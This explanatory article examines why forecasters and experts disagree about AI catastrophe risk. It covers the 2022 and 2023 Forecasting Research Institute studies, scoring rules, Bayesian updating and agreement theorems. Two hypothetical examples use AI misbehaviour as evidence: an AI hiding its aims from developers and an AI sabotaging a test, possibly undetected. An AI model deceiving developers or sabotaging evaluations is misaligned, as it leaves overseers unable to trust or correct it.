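# Can evidence change the minds of people who disagree about AI risk? Forecasting tournaments and persuasion

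## The disagreement about AI risk and how a change of mind is measured

An existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) means human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers, caused by AI. Researchers, forecasters and AI developers disagree widely about how probable it is. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, set up a debate between 22 people from the two ends of the range of estimates. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% in the skeptical group and 25% in the concerned group, a 250-fold difference, as Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*.

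Many people call the number P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has lately reached the general public. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported a rise in questions about it after a warning from the AI company Anthropic. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

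### Timelines and risk

Two disputes hide in that one number. One is about timelines: when will powerful AI arrive? The other is about risk: how dangerous will it be? If a catastrophe of this kind requires powerful AI first, the two combine by multiplication:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)

Someone who expects powerful AI later can still give a higher estimate of its risk. In a hypothetical example, Ana is 95% sure that powerful AI will arrive by 2100, and expects it within ten years, but gives only a 1% chance that it then ruins civilization. Her total risk estimate is just under 1%. Ben gives powerful AI a 30% chance of arriving this century, but a 50% chance of ruining civilization if it does. His total is 15%, about sixteen times Ana's.

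Real forecasters disagree in much the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, its account of the 2023 debate, defines powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic put the chance of such AI by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. Yet at the end of the project, the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12%, while the concerned participants' was 20%.

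This limits how much news of faster progress can raise a skeptic's estimate of the risk. A skeptic who already puts the chance of powerful AI at 90% can raise it only to 100%, which by the formula above increases the estimated risk from 0.12% to about 0.13%. This calculation is rough because medians do not multiply exactly and the formula ignores dates. Powerful AI that arrives in 2030 leaves seventy years of the century for something to go wrong, compared with five years if it arrives in 2095. The two camps share a timeline for AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work, but they disagree about when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future. When FRI asked, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

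### Superforecasters and domain experts

Much of the evidence on this disagreement compares superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, usually about world events. The category grew out of work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed that eminent pundits make vague predictions and are seldom held accountable for them. His remedy, as Harford describes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A forecasting tournament does this with many people and many questions at once. Domain experts are included for their knowledge of a subject such as AI or biosecurity, whether or not anyone has scored their predictions.

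There are reasons to listen to both superforecasters and experts, and reasons to doubt each. Superforecasters have a track record, but a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says it covers only horizons of two years or less. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Experts know how the technology works, which may matter more when there is no precedent. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expect specialists to predict too many events that fit their own theories and to be slow to notice when events contradict those theories.

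The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction, in the hope that the two groups would converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. They did not converge, and 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* gives their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

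The terms "superforecaster" and "skeptic" are not interchangeable, since FRI's skeptical group in 2023 included two domain experts alongside nine superforecasters. The experts in such studies also don't represent their whole profession. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

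### How a forecast earns a score

A probability forecast states how likely a specific event is, such as a certain AI system passing a certain exam by 31 December. A forecasting question resolves when it gets its official answer under rules written beforehand. Without such rules, a forecast can't be scored. For example, someone who warns that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis hasn't defined a crisis or given a date.

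The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose Ana gives the exam question 80% and Ben gives it 30%. If the system passes, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben 0.49. If it fails, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Karger and colleagues use a version that doubles all these numbers, so that the worst possible score is 2 and the shrug costs 0.5.)

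Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes p but reports f expects a penalty of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. If Ana believes 80%, her expected penalty is 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.20 if she exaggerates to 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

The Brier score works less well for very small probabilities, which are the subject of much of the argument about AI. If one person gives an event a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it happens, their scores are 0.998 and 0.980. These are almost the same, although the second person thought the event ten times as likely. For existential risks, Karger and colleagues prefer a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually occurred. Under this rule the two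 people score −6.9 and −4.6, with higher numbers better, and anyone who gave the event a probability of zero scores minus infinity.

No choice of rule shortens the wait for an answer. Most of today's forecasters will be dead by 2100, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to award a prize. Harford notes that "set a deadline and wait" is not a wholly satisfactory approach to forecasts about the death of all humans. Survival would also be only weak evidence for the skeptics. They initially gave a 99.9% probability that the world would reach 2100 unharmed, and the concerned group gave 75%, so that outcome would favor the skeptics by a factor of only 1.33.

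People may forecast differently when their forecasts won't be scored. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk in the 2022 tournament made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already think when they are less likely to be embarrassed. That may be right, but people who sincerely believed that the danger lies in later decades would produce the same pattern.

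There are partial substitutes for waiting. Forecasters can answer short-run questions that seem to bear on the long-run one. Their answers can be scored against real outcomes, though the relevance of those scores to the long-run question is doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Tetlock is also part of a newer project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, because people can observe whether these happen. Another substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. It gives scores within days, but two groups that share a misconception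 can predict each other perfectly.

### What counts as a changed mind

A study that reports whether minds changed may be measuring any of three different things: whether individuals changed their estimates, whether a group's median estimate changed, or whether the gap between groups narrowed. In the invented example below, each group starts with three members, every number outside the last column is a percentage, and the gap is the distance between the two medians.

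| What happens | Skeptical group | Concerned group | Medians | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 6 | 10, 20, 24 | 2 and 20 | 18 |
| Four people change their forecasts | 0.5, 2, 9 | 15, 20, 40 | 2 and 20 | 18 |
| The lowest forecaster in each group drops out | 2, 6 | 20, 24 | 4 and 22 | 18 |
| The highest concerned forecaster drops out | 1, 2, 6 | 10, 20 | 2 and 15 | 13 |
| Everyone goes up by three points | 4, 5, 9 | 13, 23, 27 | 5 and 23 | 18 |

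In the second row, four of the six people have changed their minds, one of them from 24% to 40%, but comparing only the medians would show no change. In the third row, both medians rise, and in the fourth, the gap shrinks by more than a quarter, but only because people dropped out, not because anyone changed their mind. Dropout on this scale is plausible, since about half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters left the 2022 tournament before the end.

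A gap between medians can narrow only if at least one median moves, but a study may measure the gap between averages instead. If the concerned forecaster at 24% comes down to 21%, the concerned group's average falls from 18% to 17% while its median stays at 20%, so the camps get closer by average but not by median. The result also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. If everyone goes up by three points, the medians rise from 20% and 2% to 23% and 5%. The difference is still 18 points, but the concerned median falls from ten times the skeptical one to less than five times.

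Repeated surveys are even weaker evidence about individuals if each round questions different people. Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, 60 put the risk at 2% and 40 put it at 20%, so the median is 2%. If 50 newcomers who all say 20% join over the next two years, 90 of the 150 researchers now give the higher figure, and the median rises tenfold to 20% although nobody has changed their mind. The median can also stay flat while individuals make large changes that cancel out. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by using a panel, in which the same people answer each time.

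A change in a question's wording can also look like a change of mind. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of the probability of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Practiced forecasters are probably less affected by wording, but nobody in the discussion of that result could say how much less.

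A forecast can stay the same while the thinking behind it changes. Lohn imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. The natural guess at the probability of a star, based on the visible faces, is one in three. Lohn therefore suggests that experts divide their confidence into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. A forecast of 25% might stand for 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or for 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Someone who moved from the second state to the first would have learned a great deal but would still report 25%.

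Lohn suspects that loose terminology of this kind explains some of the disagreement about AI. That may be so, but it is unlikely to explain a 250-fold difference, since the two groups in the 2023 debate could summarize each other's arguments well.

Asking people whether they changed their minds often produces an unclear answer. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and about 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Before-and-after forecasts avoid this ambiguity, but they don't show what caused a change. Many participants in FRI's debate who revised their forecasts did not credit the arguments they had heard there.

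### Persuasion and accuracy

Suppose an argument does move someone. Whether it has also made that person more accurate is a separate matter, and Karger and colleagues propose a way to measure it. If a reader's forecast is p before an explanation and p + Δ after it, the explanation earns

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

averaged over all its readers. This is the improvement in their Brier scores. Say a reader goes from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the explanation earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. If it does not, the explanation earns 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. The reader was equally persuaded in both cases, and in one of them would have done better not to listen. The organizers of the 2022 tournament designed its incentives on this principle, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so that participants gained from explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

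The formula needs y, which nobody knows for catastrophe by 2100. Researchers who study persuasion on other topics can use questions with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and climate change judged disputed factual claims with the help of AI advisers. The researchers could check the claims, so they measured changes of belief, accuracy, and calibration (how well people's confidence matches how often they are right) separately. On AI catastrophe, researchers can measure changes of belief but only guess at accuracy and calibration. If two camps both came to put the risk at 5%, they would agree but could still both be badly wrong.

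People who want to change these estimates have tried argument, through readings, talks and conversations, and structured debate between opponents. They have also asked forecasters to say in advance what would change their minds, and have cited good track records as a reason for others to defer. Meanwhile, AI has kept advancing, and events may change the minds of people these efforts haven't reached.

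## What evidence can and cannot do to two people who start far apart

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. In this form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

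In the 2023 debate, the skeptics began by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group began at 25%. Suppose one person from each group, still holding those estimates, learns that investigators have caught a leading AI system hiding its aims from its developers. Both think this discovery had a 50% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 10 and each person's odds of catastrophe should rise tenfold. The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%. The concerned person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. Both interpreted the evidence the same way and neither made a mistake, but the gap between them grew from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

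On the log-odds scale, the gap has not changed. With logarithms to base 10, multiplying the odds by 10 adds 1 to the log odds, wherever a person starts. The skeptic moves from −3.0 to −2.0 and the concerned person from −0.5 to 0.5, so they remain 2.5 apart. Further discoveries of the same strength, each independent of the others, would have these effects:

| Discoveries | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap (points) | Gap (log odds) |
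|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 77% | 76 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9% | 97% | 88 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 91% | 99.97% | 9 | 2.5 |

The percentages eventually come together, because nobody can go above 100%, but they move much further apart first. To reach 25%, where the concerned person started, the skeptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333, which would take the concerned person to 99%. Such evidence can have at most a 0.3% chance of turning up if no catastrophe is coming. A better AI model released on schedule can't be such evidence, since the skeptic already expected it. The ratios of many weaker pieces of evidence could multiply to 333, but only if the pieces are independent. Ten news reports of the same incident count as one piece of evidence.

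Reassuring evidence has the opposite effect on the percentages. With a likelihood ratio of 1/10, the skeptic falls to 0.01% and the concerned person to about 3%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 3, although their log odds are still 2.5 apart.

Two people who interpret evidence the same way can't move in opposite directions after seeing it, whether toward each other or apart. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point out that if two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses, they must also agree on which hypothesis it favors, so their estimates move in the same direction. Earlier writers tended to treat moving apart on the same data as always irrational, but moving toward each other as sometimes rational. The simple model rules out both. If a skeptic's estimate of the risk rises and a concerned person's falls after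 the same discussion, they must have interpreted something in it differently, learned different things from it, or given weight to each other's opinions.

### Moving toward another person's opinion

An opinion can be evidence. If a careful colleague puts the risk at 25%, that estimate reflects everything the colleague has seen. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that, under certain conditions, this evidence is strong enough to remove the disagreement entirely.

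He assumes that the two people have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had exactly the same information. Each then updates by Bayes' rule on whatever private information they receive. He also assumes that their estimates are common knowledge, so each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. If all this holds, their estimates must be equal, even if their private information differs greatly.

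Suppose Ana and Ben have the same prior, and it is common knowledge between them that her estimate is 60% and his is 40%. Consider a third person with that prior who knows only what is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. In every situation compatible with that knowledge, Ana's private information leads her to 60%, so the third person, averaging over those situations, should also estimate 60%. The same reasoning about Ben gives 40%. The same prior and information can't give both estimates, so the disagreement is impossible.

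Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, is drawn, and Ana and Ben estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Suppose the card is a 1. Ana knows it is a 1 or a 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Ben has ruled out only the 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but a further layer of knowledge is missing, because Ben doesn't know that Ana knows his. As far as he can tell, the card might be a 3, in which case Ana wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

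Talking supplies the missing knowledge. Ana learns nothing new when Ben announces 1/3. But if she had been looking at the upper pair, she would now know that the card was a 3 and would drop to zero. She repeats 1/2 instead, and Ben learns from her unchanged estimate that the card is a 1 or a 2, so he moves to 1/2 as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this works in general. If two people share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of private information, they will reach the same estimate just by announcing their estimates in turn and revising them. For any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last round and then agree. The number they agree on may differ from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence, though the paper shows that such cases are rare.

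An estimate does not show how much evidence lies behind it. In an example of Aumann's, two people know nothing about a coin's bias. One tosses it and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it and gets tails, so he puts it at 1/3. If each knows the other had one toss, they can swap estimates and settle on 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, and one head in four also gives 1/3. People who don't know how many tosses the other had may give more weight to their own tosses, and will need to swap estimates more times to agree. Estimates of AI risk have the same problem, since 25% might come from years of work or from a quick guess.

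A long deadlock does not prove that someone is being unreasonable. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation, provided that nobody claims complete certainty and is then contradicted. Two people could rationally both say 25% for several turns and then both jump to 75%. But the proof relies on private information invented to fit the transcript, so it gives no reason to believe that real deadlocks are rational.

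### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) illustrates an uncomfortable implication of these theorems with John and Mary, who each glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would think as she does given the same information, she has no reason to favor her own glimpse just because it was hers. If her eyesight is better, both of them should give her glimpse more weight.

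They also show that the result requires John and Mary to share a common prior, but not to be perfect reasoners. They can be unsure whether they heard each other correctly, as long as they think a misunderstanding is unlikely. They can have biases, as long as each can suspect those biases and correct for them. They also don't need to know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

If John says a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three, provided they are using each other's opinions properly. In practice, people can usually predict that it will be above three, because they expect the other person to resist changing his mind. Cowen and Hanson take this as a sign that John isn't using all the information in Mary's answer.

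Cowen and Hanson's explanation is that people start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticize this habit when they see it in others, such as a school administrator who picks his own son for an award. Cowen and Hanson therefore tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. They mean that people break standards of reasoning to which they hold everyone else and deceive themselves about doing so, not that people lie about their opinions.

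In disagreements about AI risk, a lack of common knowledge is probably not the main obstacle, since the two camps in the 2023 debate understood each other's arguments and the theorems tolerate some misunderstanding. It is much more doubtful that the two sides share a common prior, because there is no track record of civilizations building powerful AI to give everyone the same starting point. One person might start from how often predictions of doom have failed, and another from what happened to other species when humans became more capable than they were. The resulting probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude before either person looks at any evidence about AI.

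The two sides also have little trust in each other. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Skeptics can point to the experts' ties to effective altruism, and concerned people can point out that the superforecasters built their record on short-term questions. Cowen and Hanson would reply that who is more biased is itself a question of fact, so the two sides should be able to agree on that too. That is true in theory, but there is even less evidence about who is more biased than there is about AI risk.

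Much of the evidence about AI is public, too. The theorems rely on people revealing private information to each other, but two people who have read the same papers may have little to reveal. A forecast of 25% then mainly reflects how the forecaster weighs familiar arguments. Cowen and Hanson think this is still useful, since averaging over several ways of thinking about a problem is safer than relying on one.

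Two people who agreed to split the difference would still have to choose a scale. The midpoint between 0.1% and 25% is about 12.5% when measured in percentage points but only 1.8% in log odds. The skeptic would concede far more by moving to 12.5%, and the concerned person by moving to 1.8%.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

So far, the skeptic and the concerned person have agreed on what the evidence means. If they disagree about that, the same facts can push them in opposite directions without either reasoning badly. Jern and colleagues illustrate this with two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident in their original diagnosis. This can be rational if what the result means depends on something else, such as the patient's blood sugar.

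With invented numbers, suppose a high cholesterol result has a 60% chance if the patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. In the other two cases, it has a 40% chance. Both doctors accept these figures. But Doctor A is 90% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low, and Doctor B is 90% sure that it is high. For Doctor A, the chance of a high result is 58% under Disease 1 and 42% under Disease 2, a likelihood ratio of 1.38 in favor of Disease 1. For Doctor B, the figures are reversed and the ratio is 0.72. Their estimates that the patient has Disease 1 are:

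| | Before the test | After a high result | After a low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 60% | 67% | 52% |
| Doctor B | 40% | 33% | 48% |

A high cholesterol result moves their beliefs further apart, while a low one moves them closer together. A blood sugar test would settle this part of their dispute, because they would then agree on which disease the cholesterol result made more likely.

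Disputes about AI could easily have this structure. Suppose a company catches an AI system sabotaging a test and shuts it down. Someone who thinks companies catch nearly all such failures may be reassured that the safeguards worked, while someone who thinks they catch only the clumsiest may be alarmed. The two would have to settle how many failures go unnoticed before they could agree on whether the incident was good or bad news. In a precedent from Plous (1991), a study that Jern and colleagues review, people's beliefs about nuclear power diverged after they read about an averted catastrophe.

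In the best-known of these studies, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies with conflicting results on whether it deters crime. Both sides became more convinced of their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper attributed this to biased processing, which is related to motivated reasoning. Jern and colleagues argue that a reader could reasonably become more convinced by assuming that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagree with the reader. They also ran an experiment in which people tended to move in the directions that probability theory predicts. Their work shows that polarization need not be irrational, but it can't show what the readers in the 1979 study were thinking.

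### Estimates a person expects to hold later

Before the cholesterol result arrives, neither doctor can expect it to strengthen their diagnosis on average. Doctor A sees a 51.6% chance of a high result, which would raise the estimate to 67.4%, and a 48.4% chance of a low one, which would lower it to 52.1%. The probability-weighted average is 60%, the same as Doctor A's current estimate.

If someone updates by Bayes' rule, their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who is at 10% but expects to be at 20% on average after reading next year's news already has a reason to move to 20% today.

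People can follow the rule and still predict which way their confidence will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person's confidence will probably rise by one point, which is balanced by a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

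Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It should then rise by 8 points if the model turns out to be scary smart and fall by 32 if it doesn't. But people may not account for how they expect to react. The same person might say 10% today and then jump to 50% when they see the model, even though they already thought it would probably be scary smart.

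Carlsmith thinks that many people, himself included, have made this mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, which implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival if faced with such systems. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He compares the error to that of soldiers who know before they leave home that war is terrible, but only grasp it in the trenches.

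The rule especially limits people who give very low estimates. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their estimate will ever rise x-fold. For the skeptic at 0.1%, that means at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%. If the skeptic thought there was a 5% chance of ending up at 10%, that possibility alone would make today's estimate at least 0.5%, five times what it is. The concerned person at 25%, however, can consistently think there is about a 75% chance that they will one day be at 0.1%, because they already think that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe.

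Carlsmith applies this to a skeptic who puts the risk at one in five million, then sees an impressive GPT-6 and starts to feel that 1% is about right. That person should have thought there was at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of their estimate rising that far. Yet they may have expected all along that GPT-6 would be this impressive. The same problem arises for skeptics who are waiting for a paper in *Nature* or for experts to worry, if they think there is a fair chance of seeing either.

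Some people can reasonably expect to become more worried. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, people in a boat on a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so their chance of death is 8%. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. A skeptic who expects powerful AI but thinks it is probably safe is in the same position. But seeing no sign justifies only the small rise from 8% to 10%, not a jump to 50%.

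Carlsmith does not survey how many people break the rule, and violations are hard to detect. People who did not expect AI to improve so quickly were right to become more worried when it did. A series of increases also looks more predictable afterwards than it was at the time. If a hundred skeptics all raise their estimates after the same surprising model, they are reacting to one surprise, so their increases should not be counted as a hundred separate errors.

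The rule also applies only to future estimates that a person has reason to trust. As Carlsmith notes, someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now. Very small probabilities are another problem. Someone asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10^50 and then 1 in 10^40. The second answer is ten billion times higher, but the person meant only "very low" by the first. Some estimates of AI risk may be no more precise. If so, Carlsmith advises admitting that the old number was wrong rather than holding down the new one for consistency.

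The deepest objection, from *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023), is to the rule itself. Dorst accepts that standard Bayesian models imply the rule and that the doctors in Jern and colleagues' example obey it. But he argues that those models don't allow a rational person to be unsure whether they have interpreted the evidence correctly. In his example, a solver sees a string with some letters missing and has to judge whether any word fits. The solver starts out 50% confident that one does. If they find a word, they go to 100%. If they don't, they stay near 50%, because they can't tell whether there is no word or they have missed it.

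Suppose half of the puzzles have a solution and the solver finds half of those, and so becomes certain about a quarter of all puzzles. A perfect Bayesian who knew these figures would start out 50% confident that a puzzle has a solution and drop to 33% after failing to find one, so average confidence would stay at 50%. A solver who is unsure what a failure means might drop only to 47%, which would raise the average to about 60%. This solver can predict the rise before starting. Dorst proves that such updates can still be expected to make a person more accurate, and that nobody could exploit them with a set of bets the person is sure to lose.

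Arguments about AI may have the same asymmetry. Finding a convincing route to catastrophe gives a reader clear evidence, but a reader who finds none may just have missed it. A reader looking for such routes could therefore expect further study to raise their estimate of the risk, and still be right to keep studying. A skeptic searching for flaws in those arguments could drift the other way for the same reason. Dorst defends the people more than their conclusions, since he accepts that a series of sensible steps can lead predictably away from the truth. His defense also applies less well to someone who forecast a capable model, saw it arrive on schedule and became frightened anyway. The model's arrival was not ambiguous, though what it implies for the risk of catastrophe may be.

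## The 2022 tournament that paid people to persuade each other

The theorems about agreement describe people who exchange estimates until neither can learn more from the other. In 2022 FRI tried something similar with 169 people, rewarding accuracy and explanations that persuaded others. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October and covered threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Avital Morris, who reviewed the tournament with FRI, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, including the chance of extinction from AI.

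### Recruitment, teams and rewards

Anyone could volunteer for the tournament. The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked people to answer questions about their views on existential risk, and said teams would write explanations to change other people's views "in the right direction". The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants they would compete on how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasive their reasons were. The organizers also contacted university departments, research labs and organizations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

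Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 who study long-run risks in general. About 44% of the experts had worked on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

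The other 89 participants were superforecasters. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the numbers, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That must be a mistake, because Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk.

Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). First, participants made forecasts alone. Next, they revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The expert teams mixed subjects, so an AI researcher could end up debating a climate scientist. Then the organizers combined each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and forecast again, as Matt Clancy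 explains in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had to give reasons for their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million words.

The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the central ones about catastrophe and extinction, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. The organizers could check answers to the shorter-run questions against events and reward accuracy. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. For forecasts about years after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring.

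### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger and colleagues had argued earlier in 2022 that when a topic can't be scored objectively, tournaments should measure how well people predict other forecasters' judgments. In the XPT, participants who were asked about extinction from AI by 2100 gave their own estimates and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organizers gave the highest scores to the predictions closest to each group's actual answers.

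The example below uses the tournament's final medians for that question, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The two participants are invented, and the penalty is the sum of their squared errors in percentage points, a simple rule chosen for illustration.

| | Own estimate | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15% | 1% | 4% | 0.62² + 1² = 1.4 |
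| Ben | 0.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 0.12² + 6² = 36.0 |

Ana wins easily, although her own estimate is far above both medians. Ben knew what superforecasters thought but misjudged the experts.

The method is meant to encourage people to look for the truth. If Ana expects the others to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to study the same evidence and work out what it supports. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about the distant future.

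But both groups can make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence, properly understood, supports an estimate of 10%, but both groups have relied on the same flawed article and say 1%. Someone who spots the flaw and expects everyone else to spot it too will predict a median of 10% for both groups and get a penalty of 162. Someone who knows only that everybody has read the article can predict 1% for both groups and get a perfect score. The person who spotted the flaw could also get a perfect score by predicting 1% while privately believing 10%.

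Reciprocal scoring matters for persuasion as well as accuracy, because it gives participants a reason to understand the other camp but no reason to agree with it. They can earn a high score by learning exactly what the other camp thinks while keeping their own opinion.

### What the two groups concluded

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these final medians for AI:

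| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figures come from only 30 people for catastrophe and 29 for extinction. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters grows with time in percentage points, but the ratio shrinks. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', while their median for extinction by 2100 is about 8 times as high. The early ratios may not mean much, since Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

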